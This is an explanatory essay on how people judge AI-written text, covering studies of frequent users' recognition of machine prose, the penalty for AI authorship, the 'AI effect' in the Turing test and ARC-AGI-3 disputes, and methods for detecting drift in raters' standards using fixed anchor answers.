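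Liking carries over only if readers also pick up what the texts have in common, and frequent users do. Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025) gave nine people 60 short non-fiction articles, with no training or feedback, in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks are accurate and robust*. Half the articles came from American publications, and GPT-4o wrote the other half from the same titles and subtitles.

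Four of the nine participants did not use language models or used them only for tasks other than writing. They recognised 57% of the AI articles but also mislabelled about 52% of the human ones as AI, so they did little better than guessing. The five who often wrote or edited with language models recognised 93% of the AI articles and mislabelled only 3% of the human ones. Over five rounds and 300 articles, the majority vote of these five was wrong on only one article.

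Nine people are too few to show how well users in general would do, and people who edit text for a living may notice style more than others do. Still, the frequent users seem to have learned a general style, not just one model's habits. Four of them had never used Claude, yet three of these recognised at least 96.7% of its articles. The fourth, who relied heavily on particular words, recognised 80%.

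A user's familiarity with one generation of models may not fully carry over to the next. When the AI articles came from o1-pro, a newer OpenAI model, one of the five recognised only 17% of them, compared with 87% of those from GPT-4o.

### Whether regular users like it more

*Thoughtful, Confused, or Untrustworthy* (2025), a study of how people see AI writing tools, found that daily users were more comfortable reading the generated text than less frequent users. Daily and weekly users also trusted the tools more. But frequency of use explained less than 1% of the variation in comfort. People may also use the tools more because they are already comfortable with machine-written text, and their trust may reflect their opinion of the tool as much as a liking for its prose.

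A better test compares machine-written and human text on the same task without telling readers who wrote it. In *I, ChatGPT*, Appel, Malecki and colleagues (2025) had 100 German students and ChatGPT write short stories on the same 100 topics. Then 380 readers each read and rated one story, with no mention of AI. They enjoyed both kinds about equally (4.94 out of 7 for ChatGPT's stories and 4.89 for the students') but felt less absorbed in ChatGPT's (4.65 against 4.90).

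Appel and colleagues also asked readers how intensively they had used chatbots in the past year. If use creates a taste for the style, ChatGPT's stories should do better, compared with the students', among heavier users:

| Rating (1 to 7) | Gain for ChatGPT's stories per standard deviation of chatbot use | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Absorption in the story | 0.14 | 0.12 |
| Novelty | 0.15 | 0.16 |
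| Enjoyment | 0.18 | 0.14 |
| Appreciation | 0.27 | 0.16 |
| Impression that a professional wrote it | 0.31 | 0.16 |

All five differences are in the direction that mere exposure predicts, but only the last is statistically significant, and barely (P = .049). The five differences also aren't independent evidence, because the same readers gave all the ratings and people who enjoyed a story tended to rate it highly on everything. For enjoyment, the data are compatible with anything from a loss of about 0.1 points to a gain of about 0.45.

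GPT-3.5 wrote the stories in September 2023. Readers who knew later models might have recognised less of its style. Short stories also differ a lot from the advice and explanations people usually get from an assistant.

In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (2025), college-educated general readers judged excerpts by AI and by expert human writers. They preferred the AI's writing for quality, with an odds ratio of 1.82, where 1 would mean no preference. This result doesn't show where the preference came from, as the readers may have liked fluent, clear prose before they read a chatbot's answer.

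### Recognition and dislike

Once readers recognise a style, they may start to think less of text written in it. When the frequent users in Russell and colleagues' study explained why they thought an AI had written an article, they most often pointed to words such as "vibrant" and "crucial". They also noticed formulaic structures and vaguely optimistic conclusions. After hundreds of chatbot answers, a reader may take an ordinary word like "crucial" as a sign that nobody put much thought into the text.

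Trained readers do seem to dislike text with more of these signs. *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* also compared readers' choices with scores from software that estimates how likely a text is to be AI-written. The higher an excerpt's score, the less often readers preferred it, but mainly among those with a master's degree in creative writing. Their dislike may come from literary training rather than experience with chatbots.

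Wang, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *Is Human-Like Text Liked by Humans?*, tested whether people could recognise machine-written text and whether they preferred it to human text. Their 19 annotators, all language-model researchers or practitioners, told the two apart 87.6% of the time across nine languages. Ten of them then chose the text they liked best. They generally preferred the human text where they could easily recognise it, as with Chinese essays, but chose machine-written text at least two thirds of the time where they had found the two harder to tell apart, as with Arabic tweets.

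Wang and colleagues take this as a sign that people favour human authors when they recognise them and otherwise tend to prefer machine-written text. But annotators could choose one human text, either of two machine-written ones, or none of them. Someone who picked a text at random would choose a machine-written one two thirds of the time, so the result could reflect indifference.

Differences in quality could also explain the preference for recognisable human text. The annotators found machine-written essays verbose and shallow, and those faults could make an essay both easier to recognise and less enjoyable. Comparing annotators who read the same texts avoids this problem. On Russian news, the annotator who recognised every human article preferred the human ones, while two less accurate annotators preferred the machine-written ones. This is consistent with recognition affecting preference,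 but the comparison includes only three people.

Research on mere exposure does not settle whether noticing the repetition weakens the effect. Bornstein and D'Agostino (1992), in *Stimulus Recognition and the Mere Exposure Effect*, cite a meta-analysis that found much larger effects for things people perceived without awareness. Perhaps people who know they have seen something before attribute the feeling of ease to the repetition and discount it. However, *Exposure Is Not Enough* found a strong effect for faces people could see (effect size 0.86) and practically none for faces they were not aware of (0.06).

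### The penalty for AI authorship

Readers can rate the same text differently depending on who they think wrote it. Raj, Berg and Seamans (2023), in *Art-ificial Intelligence*, gave people texts by ChatGPT and told some readers that ChatGPT had written them and others that a human had. This made no significant difference to ratings of short stories and factual accounts, but readers rated poems lower for creativity, quality and enjoyment when they thought ChatGPT had written them.

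The researchers then ran sixteen experiments with 27,491 participants between March 2023 and June 2024. Telling readers that an AI was involved lowered their ratings by an average of 6.2%, according to the University of Michigan's *Lit bots beware*. The researchers tried to reduce this effect by changing a story's perspective, giving the AI human traits or presenting the text as a collaboration, but none of this worked reliably. In one experiment, prize-winning stories by human writers also got lower ratings when readers thought an AI had written them.

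Greater familiarity with AI doesn't seem to remove the penalty. In the early poetry experiment, people who knew AI tools well penalized first-person poems somewhat less, but the difference was not statistically significant. The later experiments showed no consistent difference by familiarity. These experiments ended in mid-2024 and covered creative writing, so the penalty may be different now, or for practical questions, where readers may care less about who wrote the answer.

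The penalty is large enough to hide an effect of familiarity. If a reader would otherwise rate a text 5 out of 7, a 6.2% drop lowers the rating by about 0.3 points, more than the 0.18-point gain in enjoyment that Appel and colleagues found for a one-standard-deviation increase in chatbot use. Researchers studying familiarity therefore have to hide the text's source from readers or tell them all the same thing about it.

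Hiding the source may not be enough, because frequent users can work it out. In Appel and colleagues' study, readers who had used chatbots heavily rated ChatGPT's stories as more likely to be by an AI than the students' stories, by 0.56 points on a 7-point scale. Light users' ratings showed no difference. Readers who suspected an AI also enjoyed their story slightly less (correlation −0.13). The suspicion may have lowered their enjoyment, or a dull story may have made them suspect an AI. Even if suspicion caused the whole correlation, heavy users' better recognition would have lowered their enjoyment of ChatGPT's stories by only about 0.06 points.

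### Experiments that vary exposure

These comparisons between heavy and light users cannot isolate the effect of exposure. In *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models*, Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2023) had some participants spend five minutes answering GPT-4's questions about their preferences, while others described their preferences in a short paragraph without its help. Everyone then judged new cases, deciding whether they would read an article, when it is acceptable to steal a loaf of bread, or whether an email address is valid. Li and colleagues saw no effect of talking to the model on the share of people who answered yes to each question.

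This is reassuring about a brief conversation, but it provides little evidence about taste. Participants judged articles, moral cases and email addresses, not the style of an answer, and five minutes is much shorter than months of daily use. The groups were also small, with only 20 to 30 people per topic writing their own description, so a difference of 20 percentage points on a single question could easily have been due to chance.

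The evidence that people grow to like machine-written text as they read more of it therefore comes mostly from laboratory experiments with simple items, plus small and mostly non-significant differences between heavy and light users. The evidence that they grow to dislike it is no stronger. Frequent users recognise machine-written text, and people give lower ratings to work they believe an AI wrote, but nobody has shown that the same readers come to like the style less as they learn to recognise it. Some people could also come to like it more and others less, with the changes cancelling out in an average.

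A randomised experiment like the one suggested for long and short answers could separate liking for a style from feelings about AI. The two groups' assistants would differ only in their habits of phrasing, and everyone would know that an AI had written all the answers they rated. If each group preferred its own assistant's style, a general dislike of AI authorship could not explain the preference, because it would lower the ratings of both styles. Weekly ratings would show whether any liking peaked and then declined. Adding a stock phrase to some answers would show whether people had tired of the phrase or of the whole style.

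## What counts as impressive or intelligent: the AI effect

Experience with AI may also change which abilities people see as signs of intelligence in a machine. Many people once thought that playing chess well required intelligence, but chess seemed much weaker evidence of it after a computer beat the world champion. Researchers call it the *AI effect* when people stop counting an ability as a sign of intelligence once a machine has it.

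People may stop seeing a task as a sign of intelligence once a machine can do it because they want to protect a special place for humans, or because they have grown used to the feat. They may also have learned that the task was a poor test of intelligence, which would be a reasonable ground for changing their minds. Two recent disputes, over the Turing test and a set of puzzle games called ARC-AGI-3, favour this last explanation, because the main objections existed before any machine did well. The best-known experiment on the AI effect found that reading about AI makes people see traits such as humour as more essential to being human, but it did not find that people think less of logic or language.

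### Chess before and after Deep Blue

Pamela McCorduck's history of AI, *Machines Who Think*, describes the effect as an "odd paradox" in which other fields absorb the methods that work, leaving AI researchers with the problems they haven't solved. Douglas Hofstadter's *Gödel, Escher, Bach* credits the computer scientist Larry Tesler with the best-known version: "AI is whatever hasn't been done yet."

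Alan Turing wrote in 1948 that people are little tempted to see intelligence in something whose behaviour they can explain and predict, as Gonçalves (2025) recounts in *In Defense of the Turing Test and its Legacy*. Two people could therefore disagree about whether the same machine is intelligent because one of them had worked out its rules.

Chess is the standard example. In 1950, the mathematician Claude Shannon proposed it as an ideal challenge for intelligent machines, because people generally thought skilful play required "thinking". According to *Natural, Artificial, and Human Intelligences* (Pothos and Widdows, 2025), he also argued that brute force, a search through huge numbers of positions, would produce a weak player at best. But in 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, largely by brute force. Critics said it had won without understanding the game.

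These critics had a point, because a win at chess is good evidence of general reasoning only if a machine can't win without it. Suppose someone thinks there is a 10% chance that a machine can reason about many kinds of problem, and that it would have an 80% chance of beating a champion if it can and a 1% chance if it can't. A win should raise their estimate from 10% to about 90%. If they then learn that fast search gives a machine without general reasoning a 50% chance of winning, the same win should raise their estimate only to about 15%.

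Some people had dismissed chess long before Deep Blue. Turing was happy to use it as a first test of machine intelligence until 1949, when critics including the surgeon Geoffrey Jefferson and the philosopher Michael Polanyi objected. Chess didn't impress them because it follows fixed rules, and they wanted a machine to master human language instead. Anyone who held that view in 1949 and repeated it in 1997 was applying the same standard. That person would need a new reason to dismiss today's language models, and Gonçalves asks who would have claimed, before these models existed, that using language takes no intelligence.

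Explaining how a machine works doesn't show that it isn't intelligent. If it did, no machine that its engineers understood could count as intelligent, and neither could people if scientists fully explained the brain. The explanation of Deep Blue matters because its method worked for chess and very little else.

An ability can also lose its status by becoming common, even if nobody's pride is hurt and the test has no flaw. Psychologists once made numerical calculation a prominent part of intelligence tests, including L. L. Thurstone's tests of 1938, but gave it less weight after calculating machines spread. *Normality and the Turing Test* (2025) suggests that this happened because people equate intelligence with exceptional ability, and arithmetic is no longer exceptional when anyone can use a calculator.

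### What people say after reading about AI

The psychologists Erik Santoro and Benoît Monin became interested in the subject when the program AlphaGo was beating the best players of the board game Go. They noticed that people seemed defensive and kept bringing up what AI still couldn't do, as Simmons (2023) reports in *In an Age of Ubiquitous AI*. Santoro and Monin suspected that people see AI as a rival group and respond by changing their idea of what it means to be human.

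*The AI Effect* (2023) tested this. It first asked 200 people how capable humans and AI were on 20 attributes. They saw only a small gap on ten of them, such as using logic, using language and remembering things. They saw a large gap on the other ten, which included having a sense of humour, being moral, holding beliefs and feeling love.

About 800 other people then read an article. Half read "The Artificial Intelligence Revolution", and the other half read about the remarkable qualities of trees. Everyone rated how essential each of the 20 attributes was to being human. Those who had read about AI rated the attributes that AI seemed to lack higher than those who had read about trees did.

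The result held up in further experiments by the same team. One tested whether people would respond the same way to any non-human thing described in human terms, and another tested whether participants were just giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted. In a third, simply mentioning advances in AI was enough to produce the effect. The four experiments had nearly 5,000 participants in total, according to Santoro and Monin's summary.

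Neither that summary nor Simmons's article gives the size of the change. With about 400 people in each group, a difference of only 0.14 standard deviations would have been statistically significant, so the finding doesn't imply that people's views changed much.

The finding also differs from the effect McCorduck described. Santoro and Monin had expected people to rate logic and language as less essential after reading about AI, but those ratings did not fall. Participants were also rating what is essential to being human, not what shows intelligence. Someone could think love is central to being human and still regard a brilliant chess move as intelligent.

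The experiment also does not show why the ratings rose. Participants may have wanted to protect human distinctiveness, or the article may have prompted them to compare humans with machines, which people rarely do. Someone who has just read about what machines can do may notice the importance of humour or love without feeling threatened.

Other experiments suggest that AI does not always make people value human qualities more. *AI-induced dehumanization* reports that when machines showed social and emotional abilities, people saw other humans as less human. In one experiment, described by LSE, people who had seen robots behave emotionally, for example by dancing, were more likely to support inhumane working conditions, such as replacing workers' meals with shakes. When the robots instead had extreme abilities unlike a human's, people saw other humans as more human.

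These results resemble the assimilation and contrast effects that psychologists find in product ratings. The response that Santoro and Monin found might therefore weaken or reverse as AI seems to gain humour and a personality. Their participants read about AI before ChatGPT's release, and Santoro and Monin ask whether people who now use such tools every day still feel threatened.

If people define humanity by what machines can't do, less counts as distinctively human each time a machine acquires a new ability. The writer L. M. Sacasas, quoted by Walbert (2026), calls this a "human of the gaps" model, after the habit of using God to explain whatever science could not.

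### How to tell a moved goalpost from a better test

Criteria that people wrote down before they knew the result are the clearest evidence of whether their standard has changed. A critic who says in advance that passing a test would not prove intelligence, and says the same after a machine passes, has kept the same standard. But if the critic first cites machines' failure on the test as proof that they can't think, then calls the test trivial once they pass, the change needs an explanation.

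To show that criteria have changed, we have to compare earlier and later criteria from the same person or organisation. Philosophers and scientists have made more than 800 separate claims and counter-arguments about the Turing test, so almost any result will match an objection someone has already published. A critic who first raises an old objection after a machine has passed may still be right, but the objection's age doesn't show that the critic was consistent.

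A second sign is whether the critic's reason implies a testable prediction. If chess was a poor test because search alone can win, a chess machine should do badly at problems where search helps little. Saying only that the machine "isn't really thinking" gives us no prediction to test.

Criteria written in advance can't separate the two less charitable explanations, pride and habit, but an experiment might. Researchers could show people a machine's feat once or many times and tell a randomly chosen group how it works. If people had grown used to the feat, repeated viewing should make it less impressive even without an explanation. If they had learned that it was a poor test, an explanation should make it less impressive the first time they see it. To look for pride, the researchers could also say that a trained animal had performed the feat by the same method. People who only wanted to set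 themselves apart from machines should rate the feat higher when they think an animal performed it.

### GPT-4.5 and the Turing test

In the Turing test, a human interrogator exchanges text messages with a person and a machine, and then says which one is the person. Jones and Bergen (2025), in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, ran the test with 126 undergraduates and 158 people recruited online. Each interrogator talked to both partners at once for up to five minutes. The researchers analysed 1,023 rounds:

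| Machine | How often interrogators took it for the human |
|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, told to adopt a persona | 73% |
| Llama 3.1, told to adopt a persona | 56% |
| Llama 3.1, no persona | 38% |
| GPT-4.5, no persona | 36% |
| ELIZA, a chatbot from the 1960s | 23% |
| GPT-4o, no persona | 21% |

When GPT-4.5 used the persona, interrogators picked it as the human significantly more often than the 50% expected from guessing, and so more often than the real people it competed against. Jones and Bergen had registered in advance that a model would pass if interrogators did no better than chance at telling it from humans. GPT-4.5 therefore passed this version of the test, but the result doesn't settle what passing means.

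The most common objection is that people are easy to fool. Critics had made it by 1964, and the well-known paper "Turing Test Considered Harmful" repeated it in 1995, so it did not arise as a way to dismiss GPT-4.5's success. The results give it some support, since interrogators took ELIZA for a human in nearly a quarter of its rounds. However, some chose ELIZA because it seemed too rude or sarcastic to be an AI. They were comparing it with the polite assistants they knew, so their mistake came partly from experience with AI.

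A critic could also argue that it was cheating to give GPT-4.5 the persona that made it twice as likely to pass for human. The instructions described an introverted 19-year-old who uses slang, leaves out full stops and doesn't know much about the world. Jones and Bergen chose these instructions because they had worked best in an earlier trial. In 1951, Turing said it would be a gross form of cheating to arrange a machine's education so that it automatically took on an intended form, and Gonçalves concludes that machines built specifically to pass do not qualify.

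Gonçalves nevertheless accepts that language models can now pass the test. Jones and Bergen reply that developers could train a model to behave this way without instructions, and that adapting to many roles is part of what makes these models capable. This is reasonable, but it makes the result more about imitating a person than about reasoning. They themselves describe the test as a measure of how humanlike a machine is rather than a direct measure of intelligence.

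The interrogators' questions also fit the idea that people have changed what they look for. They made small talk in 61% of rounds and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. A partner's *lack* of knowledge was one of the reasons most often linked to a correct choice. Jones and Bergen suggest that, because computers now excel at logic and arithmetic, people see social intelligence as the hardest human quality to imitate.

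This need not be defensive, because an interrogator's job is to find the person, and a hard maths problem is a bad way to do that when the machine can solve it. The social questions weren't especially effective either. Interrogators did best when they said something strange or tried to make the machine ignore its instructions, and questions about human experiences were among the least useful. Frequent chatbot users were not consistently better at spotting the machine, unlike the frequent users in Russell and colleagues' study, who were very good at recognising AI-written articles. Short messages full of slang probably hid many of the habits that give a chatbot away.

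Turing also predicted that by the end of the twentieth century people could speak of machines thinking "without expecting to be contradicted". Machines now pass the test, but people still dispute whether they think. Gonçalves blames the AI effect for some of the criticism that we learn nothing from a pass. His complaint is fairest against people who used to treat fluent conversation as the hallmark of thought.

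### GPT-6 Astra and ARC-AGI-3

In September 2026, a similar dispute arose over whether OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was *artificial general intelligence* (AGI). The ARC Prize Foundation, which makes AI tests, defines AGI as the ability to learn any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. Its ARC-AGI-3 benchmark consists of unfamiliar turn-based games without instructions, so the player has to work out the rules and the goal. Ordinary people can solve every game.

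AI models did very badly on the ARC-AGI-3 games at first. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports scores of 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Opus 4.7. But ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra scored either 62.7% or 99.9%, depending on the *harness*, the software that connects a model to the games.

With the Standard harness, which is the same for every company's models, Astra could carry forward only the notes it wrote. The Provider Adapter harness uses features that OpenAI designed for its own models. It keeps Astra's hidden reasoning between turns and condenses long conversations so the model can reuse earlier work.

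The two headline scores also came from different settings for how much reasoning the model did, but the gap remains when the settings match:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |

Extra reasoning made little difference with the Provider Adapter. Astra may therefore have struggled with the Standard harness mostly because it lost track of what it had already worked out, rather than because it didn't understand the games.

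The Standard harness gives a fair comparison between models. On it, Astra scored 62.7% and OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8%. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including TNW's own, compared Sol's 7.8% with Astra's 99.9%, although the two scores came from different harnesses. The Provider Adapter is arguably better for comparing models with people, because human players also remember their reasoning from one move to the next without having to write it down.

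OpenAI announced that Astra had topped the benchmark with a score of 99.9%. ARC Prize agreed that the result was a major milestone. Its president, Greg Kamradt, called Astra a "meaningful step change" in a statement that OpenAI published at launch. But ARC Prize said it was not claiming that Astra was AGI, and its co-founder Mike Knoop wrote that "we lack evidence to call this AGI yet".

ARC Prize did not change its standard on that point, since it had already said that a near-perfect score would not prove AGI when it launched ARC-AGI-3. Its reason also fits its definition of AGI, because a limited set of games with fixed rules and clear goals can't show that a system can learn *any* human skill.

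ARC Prize wrongly forecast that AI would need many more moves than people even in games it solved. Astra, using the Provider Adapter, needed fewer moves than the typical successful player on 96% of levels. ARC Prize reported that this surpassed human parity on its measure of efficiency, whereas a group determined to protect human distinctiveness would probably have found a reason to discount the result.

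ARC Prize says that a future AGI should be able to solve the games with the Standard harness, which Astra did not fully do. But it said this in the post that reported Astra's scores, which makes the statement weaker evidence of a fixed standard than the one from the launch.

OpenAI had also objected to the Standard harness before September. In July, its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) argued that keeping the model's reasoning and condensing long conversations gave a better picture of GPT-5.6 Sol. This was before Astra's result, but after Sol had scored poorly. Developers can move the goalposts too, by asking for easier conditions when their model does badly. ARC Prize now publishes both scores with clear labels, so readers can see how much the choice of harness affects the score.

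A harder problem is that ARC Prize has said more clearly what would not prove AGI than what would. It is considering new tests of open-ended innovation and of AI that improves itself. It has always said that its tests would develop along with AI, so replacing a solved one is consistent with its position. But if ordinary people could not pass the new tests, a machine's failure would no longer show that it lacked something people have. ARC Prize could avoid some of the next dispute by publishing, before any model takes the tests, which combination of results it would accept as AGI and which harness the model would have to use.

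### Judging the machine and judging its answer

The AI effect concerns whether people see a model's success as a sign of intelligence, whereas standard drift concerns whether they find an answer good enough for their purpose. Most people trust a calculator's sums without thinking it is intelligent. *Normality and the Turing Test* notes that people may still value a skill after they stop counting it as intelligence.

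A user may therefore find a model unimpressive and still give its answer a thumbs-up. Another may be amazed that Astra can master an unfamiliar game but dislike the email it wrote for them. People who say that "AI is just predicting words" may not have become stricter about answers, and the growing strictness of Chatbot Arena visitors doesn't show that they thought the models were less intelligent than before.

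People's views about the machine can still affect how they experience its work. In *When AI Does the Work*, Milanova and Wang (2026) asked 1,511 people in the United States and 2,117 in the Netherlands to evaluate public health slogans, telling some that an AI had written them and others that a human professional had. The slogans were identical, but people found the task less meaningful when they thought an AI had written them. A person might find the task less meaningful and still judge a slogan effective.

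People who are asked only which answer is "better" may reward cleverness, usefulness or both. If clever answers became less surprising, votes could change even though people found the answers just as useful. Researchers could test this by asking people to rate the same saved answer twice, several months apart, for how useful it is and for how impressive it is that a machine wrote it. A fall in only the impressiveness rating would point to the AI effect, while a fall in the usefulness rating would mean that people had begun to require more from the answer itself.

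## Re-rating fixed answers to detect drift

Having people rate an *anchor item* (a fixed prompt and answer) at intervals is also the most direct way to measure standard drift. If its ratings change, the answer can't be the cause, because the text is the same.

Nobody appears to have re-rated fixed AI answers on a large scale, but researchers have done something similar with synthetic speech. When listeners re-rated voices from 2013 alongside modern ones, the old voices' ratings fell by a full point on a five-point scale, but their ranking stayed the same. Some or all of that drop may have come from hearing them next to better voices rather than from a lasting change in the listeners. A test of AI answers has to separate these two effects.

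### Old voices beside new ones

Researchers often measure the quality of synthetic speech with a *mean opinion score*. Listeners rate one clip at a time, usually from 1 to 5, and the researchers average the ratings. In the Blizzard Challenge, a long-running competition, teams build speech systems from the same recordings. The organisers have made clips and ratings public, so researchers can play the same clips to new listeners years later.

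Le Maguer, King and Harte (2022), in *Back to the Future*, re-rated systems from the 2013 challenge. They chose the best system of each older type and added four modern ones. The older systems scored a full point lower than in 2013. Their ranking did not change, as Cooper and Yamagishi (2023) point out in *Investigating Range-Equalizing Bias in Mean Opinion Score Ratings of Synthesized Speech*. But the new ratings no longer showed a statistically significant difference between two of the older systems, which suggests that listeners rated the older voices closer together, at the bottom of the scale, because better ones were present.

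The lost point has two possible explanations. Listeners may have come to expect more after years of hearing better synthetic voices, which would be standard drift. Or the modern voices in the same test may have made the old ones sound worse by comparison. If so, the old voices would have regained their scores if people had heard them alone. The experiment changed both the year and the surrounding voices, so its result fits either explanation.

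Cooper and Yamagishi tested how much the surrounding voices matter. They started from an earlier test, which they had described in *How do Voices from Past Speech Synthesis Challenges Compare Today?* (2021). In that test, 304 listeners rated clips from 187 sources, mostly speech systems built over more than a decade, along with some recordings of real people. For the new tests, Cooper and Yamagishi recruited 200 other listeners and played them only the best of these sources, roughly halving the number each time:

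| Sources in the test | Largest fall in one source's score | Rank correlation with the original test (top 11 only) |
|---|---|---|
| 93 | 1.05 | 0.83 |
| 46 | 1.11 | 0.68 |
| 23 | 0.89 | 0.63 |
| 11 | 1.28 | 0.31 |

Listeners tended to use the whole scale whatever they heard, which researchers call *range-equalizing bias*. In the original test, nobody gave a 1 to any clip from the top 11 sources. When listeners heard clips from only those 11 sources, they gave many 1s. They still gave high scores more often than low ones, so they kept some sense of absolute quality.

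Cooper and Yamagishi did not repeat the full test of 187 sources with the new listeners, so part of the fall could have come from those listeners being stricter. But stricter listeners would probably have lowered all the scores, and some of the best sources gained slightly while the lowest-ranked lost the most.

Most of the original order was never reliable, so the rank correlation of 0.31 is weak evidence that the order changed. The original test found a statistically significant difference in only 2 of the 55 pairs among the top 11 sources, and both pairs kept their order. The test of 11 found 25 significant differences, so the narrow range of quality helped listeners separate similar voices, but it also made their scores harder to compare with earlier ones.

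The same bias may explain why Tacotron 2, a well-known speech system, appears to have got worse. It scored 4.53 in 2018, 4.20 in a 2020 study and 3.01 in results from 2022. Cooper and Yamagishi warn that the scores aren't directly comparable, because the studies differed in their listeners, sentences and training data, among other things. But they suggest that researchers may be comparing each system with better and better ones without noticing how this affects its score.

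Scores can stay stable for at least several months when the test includes no better voices. Camp, Kenter and colleagues (2023), in *MOS vs. AB*, repeated Google listening tests within a year, using the same clips and questions. In the tests that asked for scores, listeners heard only one system, and the average score changed by 0.015 points, with a margin of error of 0.021. This doesn't rule out drift over the nine years between the 2013 challenge and its re-run, because Camp and colleagues chose a period short enough that they did not expect advances in the technology to lower the scores.

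### Old essays among new ones

Exam boards face a similar problem. If essays get lower marks this year than last year, either the students wrote worse essays or the examiners marked them more harshly. To find out which, a board can remove the marks from some of last year's essays and have this year's examiners score them along with the new ones. Testing specialists call this *trend scoring*.

Suppose last year's essays averaged 14 out of 20 and this year's essays averaged 13.5. This year's examiners then re-mark last year's essays and give them an average of 13. The examiners have become stricter by a point, and the new essays are half a point better than the old ones, although their published marks are lower.

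An exam board that finds drift can retrain examiners who have moved away from the marking scheme, or adjust the marks before students receive them. A developer of an AI assistant can also retrain its paid raters. But it can't tell the public to go back to last year's standard, and it may not want to, because the public's current standard affects whether people keep using the product.

### Setting up anchors for AI answers

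A researcher would first choose saved answers that range from clearly bad to excellent. Most should be near the borderline, because their acceptance rates change most when standards shift. Suppose raters accept one answer 50% of the time and another 98% of the time. If perceived quality is normally distributed and the raters' threshold rises by 0.3 standard deviations, acceptance falls to 38% for the borderline answer but only to 96% for the excellent one. The extreme answers are still useful for checking attention, since a rise in acceptance of a plainly wrong answer may mean that some raters are clicking carelessly.

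An answer can also get high ratings partly by luck. Anchors chosen for their high scores will therefore tend to score lower in the next round, even if nobody's standard has changed. A researcher can avoid this by using one set of ratings to choose the anchors and a second set as the baseline. Cooper and Yamagishi chose their best voices by the original scores, so luck may have exaggerated some of the falls. But each source had about 300 ratings in the original test, so luck could explain only a small part of a fall of 1.28 points.

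The researcher then saves each prompt and answer word for word, with any earlier conversation and the formatting that users saw. The researcher can't rely on asking the same model again later, because even a frozen model can give a different answer each time, and developers retire old models, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o.

In each round, raters see the anchors mixed in random order with current answers, without dates or model names, because they might mark an answer down just for being two years old. Some raters should return from earlier rounds, and others should be new and recruited in the same way each time. Returning raters show whether the same people have changed, but they may remember the anchors. New raters avoid that problem, though they may differ from the new raters in earlier rounds.

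Raters should also give two kinds of judgment. For each pair of answers to the same prompt, they choose the better one and then say whether each is acceptable. Together, the two judgments and the two groups of raters help to narrow down the cause:

| Change in how people rate the anchors | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|
| They accept fewer answers but make the same choices | Higher threshold or closer reading |
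| Their choices move toward one kind of answer | Taste shift |
| Only returning raters change | Memory, boredom or practice at rating |
| Only new raters differ from those in earlier rounds | A different pool of raters |

*DeepDrummer* (Alain, Chevalier-Boisvert and colleagues, 2020) used the mixing step in a small experiment with a program that generates drum loops. Each of 25 volunteers spent about ten minutes marking 80 loops as "like" or "dislike" while the program learned their taste. If volunteers liked more loops toward the end, the program might have improved, or they might have started to rate more generously. Alain and colleagues therefore left these ratings out of their analysis.

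After the first ten minutes, each volunteer rated 60 new loops in random order, half from the untrained version of the program and half from the trained one. The volunteers liked 37% of the untrained version's loops and about 54% of the trained version's. If they had become more generous or stricter during those ten minutes, the change should have affected their ratings of both halves, so it can't easily explain the gap.

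Alain and colleagues made new loops for this stage because volunteers might have recognised the old ones. That protected the comparison between the two versions, but nobody rated the same loop twice, so the experiment can't show whether the volunteers' standards had changed. To find out, a researcher would have to repeat some of the original loops. The better loops may also have made the worse ones sound less appealing, as with the old voices, so the gap might have been smaller if people had heard each half separately.

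In an early version of their study, Alain and colleagues asked people to choose between two loops, but listeners tended to forget the first loop by the end of the second. Forgetting should matter less with written answers, since a reader can look back at the first one.

### Correcting a score with anchors

Suppose raters accepted 82% of an assistant's answers last year and accept 78% of its latest version's answers this year, while their acceptance of the anchors fell from 80% to 70%. The assistant was 2 points ahead of the anchors last year and is 8 points ahead now, so it has gained 6 points relative to them, even though its own acceptance rate fell by 4 points. Chen and colleagues used the same logic on Chatbot Arena, with votes on other frozen models in place of saved answers.

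This correction adds the anchors' 10-point loss back to the new version's score, giving 88% by last year's standard. This is approximate, because a change in standards doesn't lower every score by the same number of points. If the new version had scored 95%, adding 10 points would give an impossible 105%.

A threshold model avoids this. If perceived quality is normally distributed with the same spread for both sets of answers, a fall from 80% to 70% means the threshold has risen by 0.32 standard deviations. Lowering it by that amount would raise the new version's score from 78% to about 86%, so its gain over the previous version would be 4 points instead of 6. The two methods give closer results when the anchors are about as good as the answers the researcher wants to correct.

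A developer who only wants to know whether the new version is better than the old one can skip the correction and have people compare saved and new answers side by side. Camp and colleagues found this method more repeatable than subtracting two systems' separate scores. Repeated tests had a correlation of 0.975 with the original results for side-by-side comparisons and 0.835 for subtraction. But side-by-side comparisons don't show how many answers people find acceptable, so developers still need the anchors to measure a change in the threshold.

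### How many ratings it takes

Small changes in standards are hard to detect because individual ratings vary so much. A standard formula gives the number of independent ratings needed in each period to detect a change in the rejection rate from *p*<sub>1</sub> to *p*<sub>2</sub>:

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*<sub>1</sub>(1 − *p*<sub>1</sub>) + *p*<sub>2</sub>(1 − *p*<sub>2</sub>)] / (*p*<sub>2</sub> − *p*<sub>1</sub>)²

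The 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real change. To detect a rise from 17% to 22%, the researcher needs about 980 ratings in each period. At the pace of Chatbot Arena's main estimate, a rise of that size would take about three months. Detecting a rise from 17% to 19% would require about 5,800 ratings in each period.

A corrected score is less certain than a raw one because it combines four percentages, each with its own error. In the example above, with 1,000 independent ratings behind each percentage, the 6-point gain has a 95% margin of error of about 5 points, so the real gain could be anywhere from about 1 to 11 points.

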